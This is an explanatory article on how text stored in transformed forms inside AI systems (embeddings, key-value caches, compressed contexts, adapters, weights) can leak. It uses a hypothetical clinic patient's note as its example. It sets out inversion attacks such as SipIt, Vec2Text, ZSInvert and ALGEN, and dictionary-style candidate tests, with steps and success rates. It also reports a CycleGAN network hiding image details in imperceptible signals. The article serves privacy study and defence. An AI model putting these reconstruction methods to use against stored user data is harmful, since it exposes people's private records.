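# How data stored in transformed form inside AI systems can leak, and how to protect it

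## How AI systems keep data in transformed form

Software converts each message into lists of numbers before a language model can respond to it. The system often stores some of these lists, either to avoid recomputing them or to find the message again later. A transformed copy is any stored numerical or compressed form of an input. These copies sit in search indexes, in the memory and on the disks of the servers that run models, in small customer-specific additions to a model, and in the models themselves. Researchers have reconstructed text from several kinds of transformed copy, so it matters who can access them, even though they look like noise to a person who opens the file. Organisations often guard them less carefully than the original text.

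A patient at a hypothetical clinic sends its AI assistant a note of about 1,200 characters. She writes that she has had panic attacks since her doctor changed her medication, names the drug and dose, and asks the clinic not to tell her husband. The clinic wrote the assistant's software but rents the language model from an outside provider and accesses it over the internet. Her note can persist in up to six forms: a text log, an embedding in the clinic's search index, a key-value cache on the provider's servers, a compressed context, an adapter trained on the clinic's records, and a trace in the weights of a later model. Few clinics would have all six, and the last depends on choices the clinic may never make.

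### The text log

The log is the ordinary copy of the conversation, and the one people usually think of. The clinic's software saves it so that the assistant can continue the conversation the next day and staff with access to the patient's file can read it. The clinic keeps it for as long as its record-keeping rules require.

The provider may keep its own log. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that the company keeps no conversation content by default, except for certain models that require 30 days of retention. If its safety systems flag an exchange, the company may keep it for up to two years.

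OpenAI's logs can also include "classifier outputs", the scores that an automatic filter assigns to a message. If a filter gave the patient's note a high score for self-harm, that score would be a transformed copy of the note. Nobody could rebuild her sentences from it, but it would still reveal that she had probably written about self-harm.

### Tokens, hidden states and the embedding

A program called a tokenizer splits the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes a family of models that Meta released for anyone to download, reports a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and an average of 3.94 English characters per token. At that rate, the patient's note is about 300 tokens long. Anyone with the vocabulary list can turn the numbers back into text.

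The model then replaces each token's number with a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every list using the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training and applied to every request. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. When it enters the first layer, a hidden state depends only on its own token. In later layers, it also depends on the tokens that came before, so the hidden state for "it" in "I stopped taking it" comes to carry information about the drug that "it" refers to.

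An embedding model follows the same steps, then reduces all the hidden states to one fixed-length list, called an embedding, commonly by averaging them or by keeping the list for a single designated token. Developers train the model to give texts with similar meanings embeddings that lie close together. The clinic computes an embedding for every note and stores it in a vector database, a search index for such lists. When a doctor searches for "anxiety after switching antidepressants", the software embeds the query, measures the angle between that embedding and each stored one, and returns the notes with the smallest angles. The patient's note can come up even if it shares no words with the query.

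An embedding stays in the index until someone deletes it. According to OpenAI's documentation, its embedding service keeps no working data after a request, apart from a 30-day log, but the vector stores it hosts for customers last until the customer deletes them. OpenAI then takes another 30 days to remove the data from its servers. The clinic's developers can read the index, and so can the company that hosts the database, any program with permission to query it, and whoever holds a backup.

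### Attention and the key-value cache

Hidden states take in earlier tokens through a calculation called attention. At each layer the model multiplies a token's hidden state *h* by three learned tables of weights and obtains three shorter lists:

- a query, *q* = *W*<sub>Q</sub>*h*
- a key, *k* = *W*<sub>K</sub>*h*
- a value, *v* = *W*<sub>V</sub>*h*

To process a new token, the model multiplies the token's query by the key of every token so far, which gives one score per token. It converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, then sums the tokens' values in those proportions. The sum goes into the new token's hidden state. Each layer runs many of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own tables.

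A hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so later text never changes the keys and values of earlier tokens. The server can therefore compute those keys and values once and keep them in a key-value cache, or KV cache. Without this cache, the server would have to reprocess the patient's entire note for every word of the reply.

Providers also keep the cache after the reply, because the next request often begins with the same text. OpenAI turns this on by default for supported models and discounts the reused tokens by up to 95%. On its recent models, the system caches only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens. The patient's note is shorter than that, but the clinic's software sends it after several pages of instructions and the earlier conversation. In the default mode, the system saves everything up to the end of the latest user message, so it caches her note without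 any request from the clinic.

Cache lifetimes vary widely between providers. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default of five minutes, which restarts each time a request uses the entry, and a paid option of one hour. Anthropic holds the cache in memory. On recent models, OpenAI's customers can choose a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours. OpenAI sets a maximum of 24 hours, and customers cannot clear the cache by hand. Google's *Context caching* gives a default of one hour for caches that customers create explicitly, and Google Cloud describes its automatic caching as partly in memory and partly "durable". DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, keeps its cache on hard disk and usually clears it within a few hours to a few days of its last use.

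*KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025), a study of traffic at a large cloud provider, found that most cached blocks are short-lived, but blocks that hold shared instructions can be reused much later. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) suggests that user text can also be worth keeping. In one customer-service workload, blocks of user text accounted for roughly two-fifths of the reuse across sessions. That study assumed that storage was unlimited and nothing was deleted, so its figures describe what would be useful to keep, which may be more than any provider keeps today.

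A conversation's cache normally lasts minutes, but *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) proposes a personal assistant that would save the cache of every conversation, along with its text, for months or years. Kfir and Kfir, who have not built the assistant, describe the resulting store as "a high-value personal-data surface".

The patient sees none of this, and the clinic sees only a count of cached tokens on its bill. The provider's systems and the people who administer the machines can read the cache. OpenAI does not share caches between organisations, so other organisations cannot request the clinic's.

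### How large the cache is

The size follows from the model's design. Take a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads in each layer, 128 numbers per head, and 2 bytes for each number. These are the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model in Meta's family. For every token the server stores a key and a value, which accounts for the first factor of two:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token

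The token itself takes about 17 bits, enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of 128,000. Its cache entry takes 1,048,576 bits, more than 60,000 times as many. For the whole note, about 1,200 bytes of text become 39 million bytes of cache. Kfir and Kfir, who assume slightly longer tokens, put the ratio of cache to text at about 29,000 for this model. At 30,000 tokens a day, a user would accumulate 49 megabytes of text and 1.44 terabytes of cache in a year.

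Other designs change the figure by a factor of about ten. In Llama 3.1 8B, 32 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, which cuts the cache to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. *Tail-Optimized Caching for LLM Inference* (2025) makes the same calculation for Vicuna-7B, an older model in which every head has its own set. DeepSeek-V3 goes further and stores one compressed list per token and layer, from which the model can derive the keys and values for all heads. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) compares its cache size with those of Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 405B, which share keys and values between heads as Llama 3.1 8B does.

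| Model | Stored for each token | Bytes per token | Cache for a 300-token note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 32 layers, 32 key-value heads | 524,288 | 157 MB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 layers, 8 key-value heads | about 516,000 | 155 MB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 layers, 8 key-value heads | 327,680 | 98 MB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 layers, 8 key-value heads | 131,072 | 39 MB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 layers, one list of 576 numbers | about 70,000 | 21 MB |
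| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 layers, 4 key-value heads | 57,344 | 17 MB |

Long inputs produce caches that are hard for server operators to accommodate. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that Llama 3 8B needs a 16.8-gigabyte cache for a context of 128,000 tokens. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how data centres run language models, observes that services that once kept nothing between requests now hold a great deal of data, because caches take up tens of gigabytes per session. Graphics processors have little memory to spare, so operators move caches to ordinary memory, then to local disks and sometimes to storage across a network. Each move gives more machines and administrators access to a copy.

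A model can have room for all the details of a text, though people often assume it keeps only the gist. A KV cache could hold every detail of the note many thousands of times over. An embedding has much less room. A list of 1,000 numbers at 4 bytes each holds 32,000 bits, whatever the length of the text. The patient's 300 tokens need about 5,100 bits, so they would fit, but a letter ten times as long would need about 51,000 without further compression. Even when the text would fit, size alone does not show that someone can recover it, since a file can be large and useless.

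### Compressed contexts

Long inputs take a lot of computation, so developers have looked for shorter substitutes. A compressed context is a small set of learned vectors that replaces a longer text in a model's input or cache. Developers train one model to turn a long text, such as 20,000 tokens of a patient's file, into perhaps 100 vectors. They adjust it until a second model gives nearly the same answers from the vectors alone as it would from the full file. The clinic could prepare a set for every patient overnight and load it whenever that patient writes. There is no standard retention period for these vectors, but it would make sense to keep them as long as the file is in use. Whoever runs the assistant can read them, as can anyone with access to its storage.

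Products offer a related feature called "compaction". OpenAI says its version replaces earlier conversation with "a shorter representation", which could be learned vectors or a written summary. Anthropic returns the compacted result to the customer, who sends it back with the next request, so the clinic in the example would hold that copy.

A few recent models build the compression into their layers. In Kimi Linear, 20 of the 27 layers keep a running state of constant size instead of a key and a value for each token. Kfir and Kfir estimate that this state takes up about 21 megabytes per conversation, but they have not checked the figure on a running system. The state would be the same size for the patient's note as for a conversation a hundred times as long.

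### Adapters and model weights

Each embedding, cache or compressed context is made from a particular text, so an operator can identify the file that came from the patient's note. Training combines many texts in the same weights. A program shows the model a passage, compares its prediction for each next token with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual token more likely. After the program repeats this over many passages, no single weight comes from one passage alone.

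The clinic might train a model on its own records so that the assistant learns the clinic's abbreviations and letter format. Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing power, and the usual alternative is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the shared model. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), training leaves the original table of weights *W* unchanged and adjusts only two thin tables, *B* and *A*. The model then uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many.

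OpenAI offers this kind of training through its fine-tuning service and keeps each job until the customer deletes it. Microsoft states that a model fine-tuned on its Azure service is available only to the customer who made it. That restriction keeps other customers from using the model, but the patient's note could still leak inside the clinic. A receptionist who cannot open the patient's file may still use the assistant, whose replies now come from weights trained partly on the note. If the adapter has memorised part of the note, meaning that someone can extract it, the clinic's access rules for the file no longer protect that part.

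The weights of a later general model are the most remote of the six copies. OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its programming interface since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic also requires express permission. The note would therefore reach a future model only if the clinic agreed or if it got there another way, for example if an employee pasted it into a consumer chatbot whose settings allow training. The copy would then last as long as anyone kept the model. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, for example, as a file of about 16 gigabytes, and no developer can recall the downloads. Developers also cannot delete one patient's contribution from the weights the way they would delete a row from a table.

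### Encoding, compression, hashing, anonymisation and encryption

People often confuse five operations that give very different protection. For example, when they hear that a system stores "only vectors" or "only hashes", they often assume the data is encrypted or anonymous.

**Encoding** rewrites data according to a rule. Tokenizers encode data, and so do models when they compute embeddings, keys and values. OpenAI's documentation says that the prompt cache "stores key-value (KV) tensors, not the tokens themselves". (A tensor is a block of numbers.) This describes the format accurately but doesn't address what a person with the same model could work out from those numbers. The weights of a commercial model are secret, but they make a poor encryption key because every customer's data passes through the same weights, any paying customer can encode texts with them, and the provider cannot replace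 them after a leak without retraining the model and recomputing every stored copy.

**Compression** reduces the number of bits used to store data. A zip file gives back the exact original, while a compressed photograph gives back something close. An embedding of a long letter is also inexact compression. It loses only details that were not useful in training, and a clinic's search index needs to preserve details such as a patient's diagnosis.

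**Hashing** turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length string, and nobody can calculate the input from that string. Providers use hashes to recognise repeated text. Anthropic holds them alongside the cache, and OpenAI uses a hash of a prompt's first tokens to help choose which machine handles the request. An ordinary hash involves no secret, so anyone can hash a guess and compare the results. A laptop can hash all of the roughly 40,000 possible dates of birth for a living person in less than a second, but a long private letter is much harder to guess. Guesses can also be tested against an embedding, and there even a nearly correct guess is useful because it produces a similar embedding, whereas changing one letter of an input changes its hash completely.

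**Anonymisation** means removing the link between data and a person, whatever the data's format. If the clinic removes the patient's name from her note, the text is still readable, and her husband might still recognise her from the drug, the date and the request. Turning the original note into an embedding does not anonymise it either, because the patient's name affects the resulting embedding.

**Encryption** scrambles data with a secret key. It is the only one of the five that requires a key, though hashes can use one to protect short inputs. With a sound method, a person without the key learns practically nothing but the length of the data, however good their guesses. Encryption can also be combined with the other four. OpenAI says that it may store KV tensors encrypted on its machines, so a thief who took such a disk without the key would get nothing useful. The protection then depends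 on who holds the key. For an ordinary cache, the provider holds it, and its server has to decrypt the tensors before the model can use them. During that time, the patient's note is in memory encoded but not encrypted.

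## When a transformed copy still reveals the original

Whether a transformed copy reveals its source depends on who is trying to read it. If the patient's husband had a stolen backup of the clinic's search index but no technical help, he would learn nothing from the embedding of her note. An engineer at the model provider, who can run the model that made the embedding, might learn a great deal. A claim about whether the source can be recovered should therefore specify what the adversary knows (which model made the copy, what sort of text went in), what they can access (one vector or one per token, the model's weights or only a service that runs it), and how much computing power they have.

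It should also specify how much of the original they obtain:

- the exact text, such as the patient's note word for word
- its meaning, for instance that someone had panic attacks after a change of medication
- one attribute, such as the name of the drug
- its presence, meaning only that this note is in the store

Recovering part of a text can do as much harm as recovering all of it. For example, an employer who recovers only the name of a drug from a patient's message can often infer the patient's condition.

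### Unique, computable and affordable

People who argue about whether vectors are reversible often confuse three claims. The first is that the transformation is injective, meaning that no two inputs produce the same copy. The second is that someone can compute the input from the copy. The third is that this computation is practical.

A transformed copy can match only one original without giving anyone a practical way to recover it. For example, a modern hash of a long letter in practice matches only that letter, but there are far too many possible letters for anyone to find it by hashing them all.

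Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argued for all three claims in the case of language models. Many researchers had assumed that a model's layers, which average and rescale their inputs, must lose information along the way. The paper's theorem concerns the hidden state *r* of a prompt's last token. If *s* and *s′* are two different prompts and *θ* stands for the model's weights, then with probability one

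*s* ≠ *s′* ⟹ *r*(*s*; *θ*) ≠ *r*(*s′*; *θ*)

The theorem requires a model that processes text from left to right, as most chat models do, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Developers must draw the initial weights at random from a continuous distribution and train for a finite number of gradient steps (the small adjustments described earlier), with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), as the usual ones are.

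The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their last states as a function of the weights:

*h*(*θ*) = ‖*r*(*s*; *θ*) − *r*(*s′*; *θ*)‖²

An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a line on a page has no area. A single choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. If the prompts differ at an early token, they set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to that token, which makes the two last states differ.

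Weights that give two different prompts the same state (a collision) may exist, but random initialization has zero probability of choosing them. Training does not lead to them either, because a gradient step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights but almost never flattens a region with volume into one without. This holds for all pairs of prompts at once because there are only finitely many. A developer could still create a collision deliberately, for example by giving two vocabulary entries identical embeddings.

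Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six existing models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code, compared the last states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons, and found no collisions. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest states were 0.001 apart, a thousand times the threshold for a collision, and the gaps were wider in later layers. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, they then took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended each token in the vocabulary in turn. They compared more than 343 billion pairs of the resulting prompts and again found no collisions.

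### Finite precision

The theorem treats weights and states as real numbers with unlimited decimal places, but computers store them in 32 bits, 16 bits or fewer. The argument about volume then no longer applies, because the possible weights form a finite grid of points, which has no volume. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to each layer separately. It acknowledges this limit and adds that training in low precision falls outside the proof.

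Long prompts must have collisions, where different prompts produce the same last state, because there are more possible prompts than possible states. A last state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. A token takes about 17 bits, so the possible prompts of 3,900 tokens already outnumber the possible states, and the model accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens.

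*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of this limit. If a model cannot distinguish values closer than *ε*, and its states have *d* numbers and stay within a radius *r*, it can tell apart at most (1 + 2*r*/*ε*)<sup>*dm*</sup> inputs that are *m* positions long. The exponent grows with *m*, so the capacity of a store with one state per token grows in proportion to the length of the text, while a store with only the last state has the same capacity for any text.

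States can also be hard to tell apart without being identical. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that some pairs of different inputs give last states that are arbitrarily close together, and that low-precision formats make them even harder to distinguish.

To measure how much rounding it takes to cause collisions in practice, Von Strauss ran up to 100,000 ordinary texts through models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families and rounded the resulting states. He found no collisions at 8 bits per number, but at 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mostly in the deepest layers. His rounding was crude, with one scale for a whole layer, and a better scheme would probably merge fewer pairs. When Nikolaou and colleagues instead reduced several models' weights to 4 bits and left the states alone, they found no collisions, and the closest states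 moved further apart. To tell whether compression has destroyed information, an operator therefore has to check the precision of the stored copy rather than the weights.

Finite precision does little to protect a 300-token note. Collisions are guaranteed only among prompts thousands of tokens long, and nearly all of those are random strings that nobody would type. An adversary only needs the copy to distinguish the patient's note from other things a patient might plausibly write.

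### Recovering a text token by token

With uniqueness alone, the adversary would have to try every possible note. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid this search with an algorithm called SipIt, which needs the hidden state at every position in one layer of the model.

The state at the first position depends only on the first token. SipIt runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the stored state, and records that token. The state at the second position depends only on the first two tokens, and the first is now known, so SipIt again needs to test only single tokens. It repeats this to the end of the text.

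For a prompt of *T* tokens and a vocabulary of size |*V*|, SipIt needs at most *T* × |*V*| tests. That is about 38 million for the patient's note, compared with 128,000³⁰⁰ for guessing the whole note at once. In practice SipIt needs far fewer tests because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. With Llama 3.1 8B, it tried roughly 270 candidates for each token, or about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

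The algorithm recovered every token in every reported test. For 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it took 28 seconds per prompt on average, while trying candidates in random order took over an hour. For 50 prompts of 10 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, with weights rounded to 4 bits, it took about nine minutes per prompt on one graphics processor. At that pace, recovering the patient's note would take four to five hours. The algorithm still recovers the correct tokens when the stored states contain small errors, as long as each error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

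All of this assumes an adversary who can run the model and inspect its internal states. Anyone can do that with Llama, whose weights are public. For a closed commercial model, only the provider or someone who had stolen the weights could. A thief who took the provider's disks but not the model could not test a candidate.

SipIt also needs a state for every position. Some systems store or transmit such states, for instance when a phone runs the first layers of a model and a server runs the rest. Nikolaou and colleagues name a leaked key-value cache as another case. A "collision attack" on the cache matches candidates directly against the stored keys and values. Nikolaou and colleagues say that exact recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

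After every gradient-based adjustment, SipIt jumps to the nearest untried token and tests it. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) instead let the search move freely through the space of embeddings, including points that correspond to no token, and test the nearest real tokens only once the model's state is close to the stored one.

One method exactly recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, when it tested up to 2,000 candidates per token. With a longer search and up to 10,000 candidates, a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, it recovered 97.5%. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SipIt recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the slower method recovered 96% at about 31 seconds per token.

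The free search's mistakes fell mostly on common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close to many others. It almost always recovered names, digits and technical terms. If the same pattern held for the patient's note, an adversary might lose an "and" but still recover the drug and the dose. The adversary could also tell, without seeing the original, whether a recovery had worked, because the accumulated mismatch between recovered and stored states was about ten orders of magnitude larger after a mistake. Słowikowski and Majewski tested only short English prompts on one small model, and they did not test any defences.

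### When there is only one vector

Many stores keep only one vector for a whole text, so an attacker cannot work token by token. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tested how much a trained decoder can recover from the last token's hidden state alone. They collected 640,000 pairs of Wikipedia passages and the states they produced, and trained a small network to convert each state into a few artificial token embeddings. A second language model then used those embeddings to write out the passage. Training took seven hours on two graphics processors, and decoding a new state afterward required no search.

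On passages of 16 tokens, the method recovered about half the tokens. The table shows average scores for four models, with the same decoder each time, on a scale from 0 to 1. The word overlap score ignores word order, and a language model assigned the scores in the other two columns.

| Model that produced the state | Word overlap | Names and other key entities | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
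| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The decoder recovered meaning better than exact wording, and the gap widened as passages grew longer. Zhao and colleagues tested passages of up to 256 tokens and found that exact recovery weakened beyond 16. The decoder also partly worked on clinical text, although it was trained only on Wikipedia. An adversary with one state from the patient's note would probably learn what the note was about but get many of the details wrong.

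This kind of attack still requires training pairs, which are easy to produce when a model's weights are public. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a similar decoder that reconstructs the meaning of a prompt from a single state of 2,048 numbers. The target was Llama 3.2 1B, whose weights are public, so the researchers could run the model themselves and record 2.68 million prompts with their states.

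Recovering half the tokens sets a lower limit on what the state contains, since a better decoder might recover more. Vec2Text showed that a method can recover much more from embeddings by repeatedly correcting its own guess.

### Why room for the text is not enough

A count of bits might seem to settle whether the missing half is still in the vector. An embedding of 1,536 numbers at 32 bits each holds 49,152 bits. A text of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 needs at most

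32 × log₂(100,000) ≈ 532 bits

so the embedding has room for it more than 90 times over.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much of a vector's capacity a model can use. They calculate that a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each could hold up to 1,931 tokens from Llama's vocabulary. They then took one text at a time and adjusted a single input vector until the model, with its weights unchanged, reproduced the text from it. Llama 3.2 1B, whose input vectors are that size, reproduced 512 tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has larger vectors, reproduced 1,568. The 8B model's limit was 792 tokens for random words, because it could no longer predict part of the text by itself.

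Kuratov and colleagues optimised each vector solely to store one text. Ordinary compression models, which have to convert any text in a single pass, rarely store more than about ten tokens per vector without loss. An embedding model is trained for search, so its training does even less to preserve wording.

The number of bits in a transformed copy proves little about how much of the original it reveals. If a program writes the number of characters in a text 1,536 times in a row, for example, the result takes up 49,152 bits but reveals only the text's length. Finding out what a large copy contains requires trying to recover the original from it.

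### Guessing from a short list

A copy far too small to hold a text can still reveal a secret with few possible values, as with the hashed dates of birth. An attacker can find the secret by checking every possible value against the stored copy, which is called a candidate test. SipIt runs one such test for each position in the text.

Suppose the clinic deletes a patient's record but keeps an embedding of the line that states her diagnosis, reduced to 16 bits for use in statistics. The form offers 100 diagnoses. Identifying one of them takes only log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits, so 16 bits can be enough, even though they are too few to reconstruct a paragraph. The adversary writes out all 100 versions of the line, embeds them with the same model, reduces them in the same way and looks for the match. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 codes. If the codes were spread evenly, the chance that any of the 99 wrong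 diagnoses shared the right one's code would be about 0.15%.

Real embeddings are not spread evenly, so two kinds of anxiety disorder might end up with the same code. The adversary would then know that she had one of the two. Even a 3-bit copy, with eight possible codes, would cut the list from 100 to about 12 on average.

The adversary doesn't need the model's weights, only permission to send the model 100 lines of text. They must also know the form's wording and repeat the clinic's steps exactly. If the diagnosis is in a long note they haven't seen, none of their candidates will match exactly, and they have to judge which comes closest. But someone who already has the whole note, perhaps from a leaked email, can test whether the clinic holds it.

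### Storage that nobody intended

In the earlier examples, the developers knew that the system was making a copy. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes an unplanned copy made by CycleGAN, a method for converting images from one style to another. The researchers trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network turned photographs into maps, another turned maps back into photographs, and the training penalised any difference between the original photograph and the reconstruction.

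One network turned photographs into street maps, and a second turned the maps back into photographs. The second network reproduced details it should have had to invent, since a street map leaves out most of what a photograph shows. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although that part of the map looked plain grey. The first network had encoded the dots in colour variations too faint to see. Training rewarded this because hiding the details was the only way to produce both a realistic map and an accurate photograph.

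A person checking the maps for private details would have approved them. But randomly changing the map's colours by about 3 levels out of 256, or saving the map as an ordinary JPEG, ruined the reconstruction. Reading the hidden signal also required the second network, which had learned the code during the same training.

Language models can leave such traces without being rewarded for it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) instructed a model to love a particular animal and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They extended the injectivity theorem to a model's outputs and proved that, under idealised conditions, no other instruction would fit the resulting data as well as the real one. There is no known way to find that best fit exactly, so they searched for an approximation using the same model that wrote the numbers. In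 18 of 20 attempts, the recovered instruction named the right animal, though its wording differed from the original.

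## Embeddings in vector databases

The clinic's search index has at least one record for each note. A record contains an embedding, an identifier and usually a few labels, such as a patient number and a date. Many systems also keep the text in the same record, because the software needs it right after a search. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), for example, the software finds the passages closest to a user's question and adds them to the language model's prompt. A thief who copies such a database can read the notes without attacking the embeddings.

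Other organisations keep the text themselves and send only the embeddings to a hosted database. The database compares a query's embedding with the stored ones and returns the ID of the closest document, which the organisation uses to look up the text. Keeping the text separate does not protect it if an attacker can reconstruct it from the embeddings.

A thief can learn something from embeddings even without a language model. Search software compares two embeddings *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between them:

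cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

A value near 1 usually means that two notes are about similar things. The thief can make the same comparison to group the records and spot near-duplicates without knowing what any group is about. If the thief knows what one patient wrote about, the labels on the neighbouring records identify other patients who probably wrote about the same thing. The thief has to invert the embeddings to get the words.

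### How Vec2Text works

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this is possible for short texts. Their adversary has a stolen embedding *e* and can send texts to the embedding model *φ* and see the results, as any paying customer can, but cannot see the model's weights. The adversary is looking for the text whose embedding comes closest to the stolen one:

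*x̂* = argmax<sub>*x*</sub> cos(*φ*(*x*), *e*)

With only one vector, the attacker can't test one token at a time as SipIt does, so Vec2Text starts from a guess and improves it:

1. A language model, trained on texts paired with their embeddings, reads the stolen embedding and writes a first guess.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the embedding model and gets its embedding back.
3. The attacker subtracts this embedding from the stolen one, which gives the size and direction of the error.
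4. A second trained model reads both embeddings, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected version.

The attacker then repeats steps 2 to 4, up to 50 times in the experiments. In a stronger version, called beam search, the attacker keeps several candidate texts in each round and continues from those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one.

One test sentence gave the date and place of birth of Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist. The first reconstruction got his name right but had the wrong day, the wrong town and a birth year of 1974 instead of 1954. The second had the right year, the third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact. Over the four rounds, the cosine similarity rose from 0.85 to 1.00.

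The table shows how often the final text matched the original exactly.

| Method | GTR-base, 32 tokens | OpenAI ada-002, about 32 tokens | OpenAI ada-002, about 81 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess only | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 correction | 0% | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| 50 corrections | 40.6% | 14.8% | 3.4% |
| 50 corrections with beam search | 92.0% | 60.9% | 8.0% |

The 92% exact recovery rate applies to passages of 32 tokens, roughly a long sentence, from the same Wikipedia collection as the training texts. The embedding model was GTR-base, which anyone can download, and the attack used the full 50 rounds with beam search. With OpenAI's model and passages of 81 tokens, the attack recovered 8% exactly, although the reconstructions still scored 84 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals.

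Morris and colleagues also tested Vec2Text on hospital notes in which other researchers had replaced the patients' details with invented names. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes that contained a name. Vec2Text recovered 26% of these notes exactly, but it recovered 89% of the full names. It did worst on detailed medical descriptions, with words such as "posterior" and "hypoxic". A thief might therefore get the right name but a garbled account of the person's condition.

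To prepare, the attacker needs about 5 million passages with their embeddings, and each pair requires one query to the embedding model. Training then takes about two days on four graphics processors, and the attacker has to repeat it for every embedding model.

### Attacks that need less preparation

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduced ZSInvert, a method that does not need separate training for each embedding model. It uses an ordinary language model to write a text one token at a time. At each step, the model proposes 30 continuations for every candidate text, and the attacker embeds them all and keeps the 30 closest to the stolen embedding. The first run starts from the prompt "tell me a story", and later runs prompt the model for sentences similar to the best one so far.

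A correction model then combines several attempts into one. Zhang and colleagues trained it in ten minutes on attempts to invert a single embedding model, and it also improved results for three others. Inverting one web passage took about 90 seconds on one graphics processor.

ZSInvert recovers less of the wording than Vec2Text. On 32-token web passages, it scored between 50 and 60 out of 100 for word overlap. On emails from the energy company Enron, GPT-4 judged that 82% to 92% of the reconstructions leaked information about the original, depending on the embedding model. This was a low bar, because GPT-4 had to answer yes if a reconstruction leaked "any information". Still, one reconstruction revealed a promotion and the new job title, in very broken English.

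ALGEN, which Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, introduced, does away with the millions of pairs. The attacker first trains a generator to turn embeddings from the attacker's own embedding model back into text. The stolen embeddings come from a different model, so the attacker needs a way to convert them. Suppose the attacker has a few texts together with their embeddings from the victim's model. Put the victim's embeddings in the rows of a table *V* and the attacker's own embeddings of the same texts in the rows of *A*. The attacker then looks for the matrix *W* that minimises

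‖*VW* − *A*‖²

Multiplying a stolen embedding by *W* gives an approximate embedding in the attacker's space, which the generator can take as input. Chen and colleagues report partial success with a single pair and the best results with about 1,000. The attacker can get the pairs from a leak or by querying the victim's model.

An attacker with a small leak and no way to query the model can use TEIA, an older method that trains a substitute for the victim's model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares TEIA with the other attacks. On two sets of OpenAI embeddings, TEIA's reconstructions scored 0.22 and 0.13 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original word sequence they preserve.

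A method called vec2vec, also from 2025, learns to translate between two embedding spaces without matched pairs. It trains on a separate collection of embeddings from each space. This can work because embedding models, whatever their design, tend to arrange texts in similar ways.

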